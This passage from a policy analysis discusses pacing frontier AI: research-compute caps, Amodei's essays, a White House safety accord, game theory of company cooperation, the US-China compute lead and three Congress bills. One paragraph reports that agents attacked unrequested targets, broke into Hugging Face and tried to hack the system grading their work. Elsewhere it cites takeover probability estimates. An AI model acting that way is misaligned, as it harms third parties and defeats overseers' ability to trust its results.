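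The number of agents a site can run also grows. If the number each H100-equivalent can run kept growing at the recent rate of about 1.8-fold a year, an exempt site with new chips could do the work of more than 500 people after four years, instead of 50, before counting gains from better software. Aguirre's speed limit would loosen in the same way, and he expects governments may need to tighten it. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

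A cap on capabilities R&D would slow this erosion if it slowed research. If software improved at 30% of its usual pace, after four years it would take about 4 H100s, instead of 0.2, to match the original 16. This assumes that all the progress comes from the capped companies. The more that comes from open-weight developers and others outside the cap, the faster the margin would shrink.

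## Could one company or one country adopt a cap alone?

A company that capped only its own research would probably lose its lead within months, so it would have strong reasons to drop the cap. The United States could keep a cap for longer. Its lead over China in AI models would allow perhaps six months to a year of delay. Its much larger lead in chips could extend that, as long as export controls hold and China does not concentrate its chips in one project.

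### From an open letter to a White House accord

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies wrote in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The first count of signers was 1,134 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), which later rose to 1,171, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made the letter easier for senior staff to sign.

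Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By his account, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. They did little damage, but he worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

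Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders such as METR's staff who have the same kind of access as employees and check whether a company keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

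On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact calling for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

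The accord has so far mainly affected auditing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors could also check how a company divides its compute, if asked.

### Stop, slow down or carry on

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

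The AI Futures Project favors a pause, though in August its members disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should start immediately, and some thought it would be neutral or only slightly good. By December, Lifland wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. The US government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. MIRI wants a worldwide halt from the start, through its draft treaty.

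Many opponents of pacing worry most about China. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier draft of his AI order because he disliked the text, and said he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead (Fortune, 2026). *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, argues that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer other countries and control their own people completely. It also argues that every month of lead matters for safety, because two countries in a close race would both abandon caution. If that is right, a country that uses up its lead early could end up in a close race just as AI becomes most dangerous.

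Pacing would also delay some benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A cap on research compute would let people keep using existing models, so it would delay only the treatments that depend on better ones. Whether that delay is justified depends mostly on how large the danger is. The AI Futures Project gives illustrative figures of a 75% chance of an AI takeover at full speed, and about 40% if the United States slowed as much as it could while staying ahead of China. Someone who puts the danger at 1% could reasonably decide that a year's delay in medical progress would do more harm than it prevents.

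Another objection is that a cap gives the government power over the companies. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only through a defined process that avoids arbitrary and secret decisions. He has reason to worry, since Basu describes him as a bogeyman for Trump's movement. A compute cap is less open to abuse than a system based on risk assessments, because the same percentage applies to every company. The AI Futures Project adds that investigators could more easily catch an official who took a bribe to let a company break a compute rule than one who made a biased judgement about risk.

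### Why a company's own cap is fragile

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rivals and cuts capabilities R&D from 66% of its compute to 15%. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, as in Gan's model, the company moves at about half its old speed and its rivals catch up in about six months. If the pace is proportional to compute itself, they catch up in about four months. After that, the cap still delays the company's own models but no longer delays the most advanced ones.

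Amodei hopes that other companies will follow a good example, in what he calls a race to the top. When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was why they chose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. This may work for practices that require little sacrifice. It is less likely to work for a strict cap, because Amodei also says a leading company has more influence on the others, and a company that adopted the cap would lose its lead.

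Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the company announced the 14-day wait and the pretraining delay. This is weak evidence of how investors would react to a real cap, because the shares had been volatile and the steps slowed Anthropic's progress only slightly.

The choice between capping and racing resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both cap their research and 1 if both race. If only one caps, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each company gets more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

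Cooperation becomes possible if the companies make the choice repeatedly and can see what the others did. The AI Futures Project suggests that risk assessments trusted by every company could create these conditions and let them slow down in steps. Audited compute reports, like the fortnightly ones Larsen and Dean propose, could do the same for a cap. A company could announce that it will keep capabilities R&D below 15% as long as its rivals' audited figures stay below 20%.

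Slow detection makes cheating much more attractive. Suppose each company keeps its cap until it sees the other cheating, and then races permanently. A company that cheats gains 1 in each fortnight before its rival notices and loses 2 in each fortnight afterwards, until one company wins the race and the gains and losses stop. If the rival notices within a fortnight, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance that the race ends in any given fortnight is above two-thirds. If the rival takes six months to notice, cheating is worthwhile once that chance is above about 8%.

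The payoffs are invented, but the example shows why disclosure works better early on: a company that expected its agents to win the race within weeks would have little to fear from retaliation. Cooperation is also harder with more companies, because one company's cheating can send all of them back to racing. The AI Futures Project calls the arrangement very fragile for this reason.

The law may be another obstacle. Amodei writes that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on. A government could remove both problems by making the cap compulsory for every frontier developer in the country.

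### How much time the American lead could buy

A national cap raises the same problem between countries. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues on game-theoretic grounds that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work, although it also cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

If China kept its present pace, a cap adopted by the United States alone could delay American progress only by the length of the American lead before China caught up, however strict the cap was. With a six-month lead, a complete halt would let China catch up in six months. A cap that halved the American pace would let China catch up in twelve months, but American companies would make six months' worth of progress in that time, so the delay would again be six months.

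Estimates of the American lead over China differ by several months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best models at two to three months, down from more than a year. Like the comparisons of open-weight models, this estimate leaves out models that American companies have not released. The AI Futures Project estimates a lead of four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. MIRI thinks a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months.

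In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), Parrack argues that the lead in models is the wrong thing to protect. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Parrack thinks that advantage will last for years. Other estimates are similar. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the US share of the world's compute at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about six to one.

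Parrack estimates that one leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Under the square-root rule, that might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. An American company could therefore use some of its lead for safety and security, then match China's speed with a fraction of its own chips.

Larsen and Dean's cap would cut the share of compute an American company uses for research from 66% to 20%, leaving it with about 30% of its research chips. If a Chinese company has about 30% as much total compute and also puts 66% of it into research, the two would then have about the same number of research chips and move at about the same speed, so the lead would stay about the same. A 15% cap would leave the American company slightly slower than its rival.

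Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail: China might pool its compute while the United States could not, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. The table uses the square-root rule to estimate how long a six-month lead would last under a 15% cap in different cases.

| Case | American company's research compute, compared with the Chinese project's | Time until China draws level |
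|---|---|---|
| Chinese rival has 3.5 times less compute in total | 80% | Over 4 years |
| China halves that gap because export controls weaken | 40% | About 16 months |
| China pools half its national compute for research | 37% to 50% | 15 to 20 months |

The third row uses end-of-2025 figures. At a nine-to-one ratio, China would have had about 1 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, half of which is 500,000 to 700,000. Parrack thinks each American company could match such a project with a small fraction of its own compute. But on these figures, OpenAI would have needed 30% to 40% of its chips to match it, well above a 15% cap.

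CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues in general terms that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match American models. China may already have enough for training runs on hundreds of thousands of chips. By 2030, though, training one frontier model could take millions, which would be harder for China to pool if export controls still held.

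Those controls are under strain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy as a choice between bargaining with China over technology and firmly enforcing the chip controls. In the first week of December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. According to Hashim and colleagues, he said he had not known about the diversion.

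The danger of losing the lead by accident is easier to manage, because a cap doesn't destroy any chips. The AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and they could quickly move chips from customers back to research. The same reserve of chips makes a sudden end to the cap dangerous. The government would also need a reliable measure of China's progress, and Chinese companies may not release their best models either.

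Slowing down may be less of a setback than the table suggests, for two reasons. Spies could take much of the American lead by stealing models or algorithms, so time spent on better security might protect more of the lead than it used up. Parrack also points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and that a steadier pace might avoid such delays. The second reason is weaker because its evidence comes from one company in one bad year.

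A larger supply of chips also has uses outside research. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States as a whole matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI across its economy and armed forces. If each of the five leading American laboratories matched the Chinese project, the United States would still have 13 times as much left.

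### What a deal with China would need

A unilateral cap would therefore give the United States limited time to negotiate, and advocates of the cap disagree about how to use that time. Lifland sees the pause itself as a signal. Anthropic wants the United States to tighten export controls first, and thinks the country is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it keeps its advantage in compute.

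In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks China will reject any agreement that fixes it permanently in second place. In his view, the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both sides. This complicates the argument from compute, because the nine-to-one ratio makes it feasible for the United States to slow down, but China would find it hard to accept a treaty that froze that ratio. The two governments have made a small start. In November, Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

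The AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing in the United States could gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades.

### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, members of Congress were discussing three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

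| Bill | Who tests the models | Could it limit research compute or the speed of progress? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, both |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Schiff | Independent organisations | Not directly; it requires approval before a model's release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Trahan | Independent organisations | Not directly; it sets no binding federal safety standards |

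The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to developing frontier models. Research compute is one such input, so CAISI could probably use this power to impose a cap on capabilities R&D, although the bill doesn't set one. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

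The Commerce Secretary could begin issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in spring 2027, CAISI could not set limits until autumn 2028. Some members of the AI Futures Project expect AI to fully automate coding before then.

The bill's chances are hard to judge. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, but only one sponsor, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican. Other AI bills have moved slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Anthropic's influence is also uncertain. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that a draft the company circulated in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Six weeks later, Amodei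 called in his essay for laws that would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Bills that have not passed by early January will lapse when the new Congress begins, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress and may be more willing to regulate AI, but Trump could veto what they pass. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already order companies to slow down with little preparation, though it accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress.
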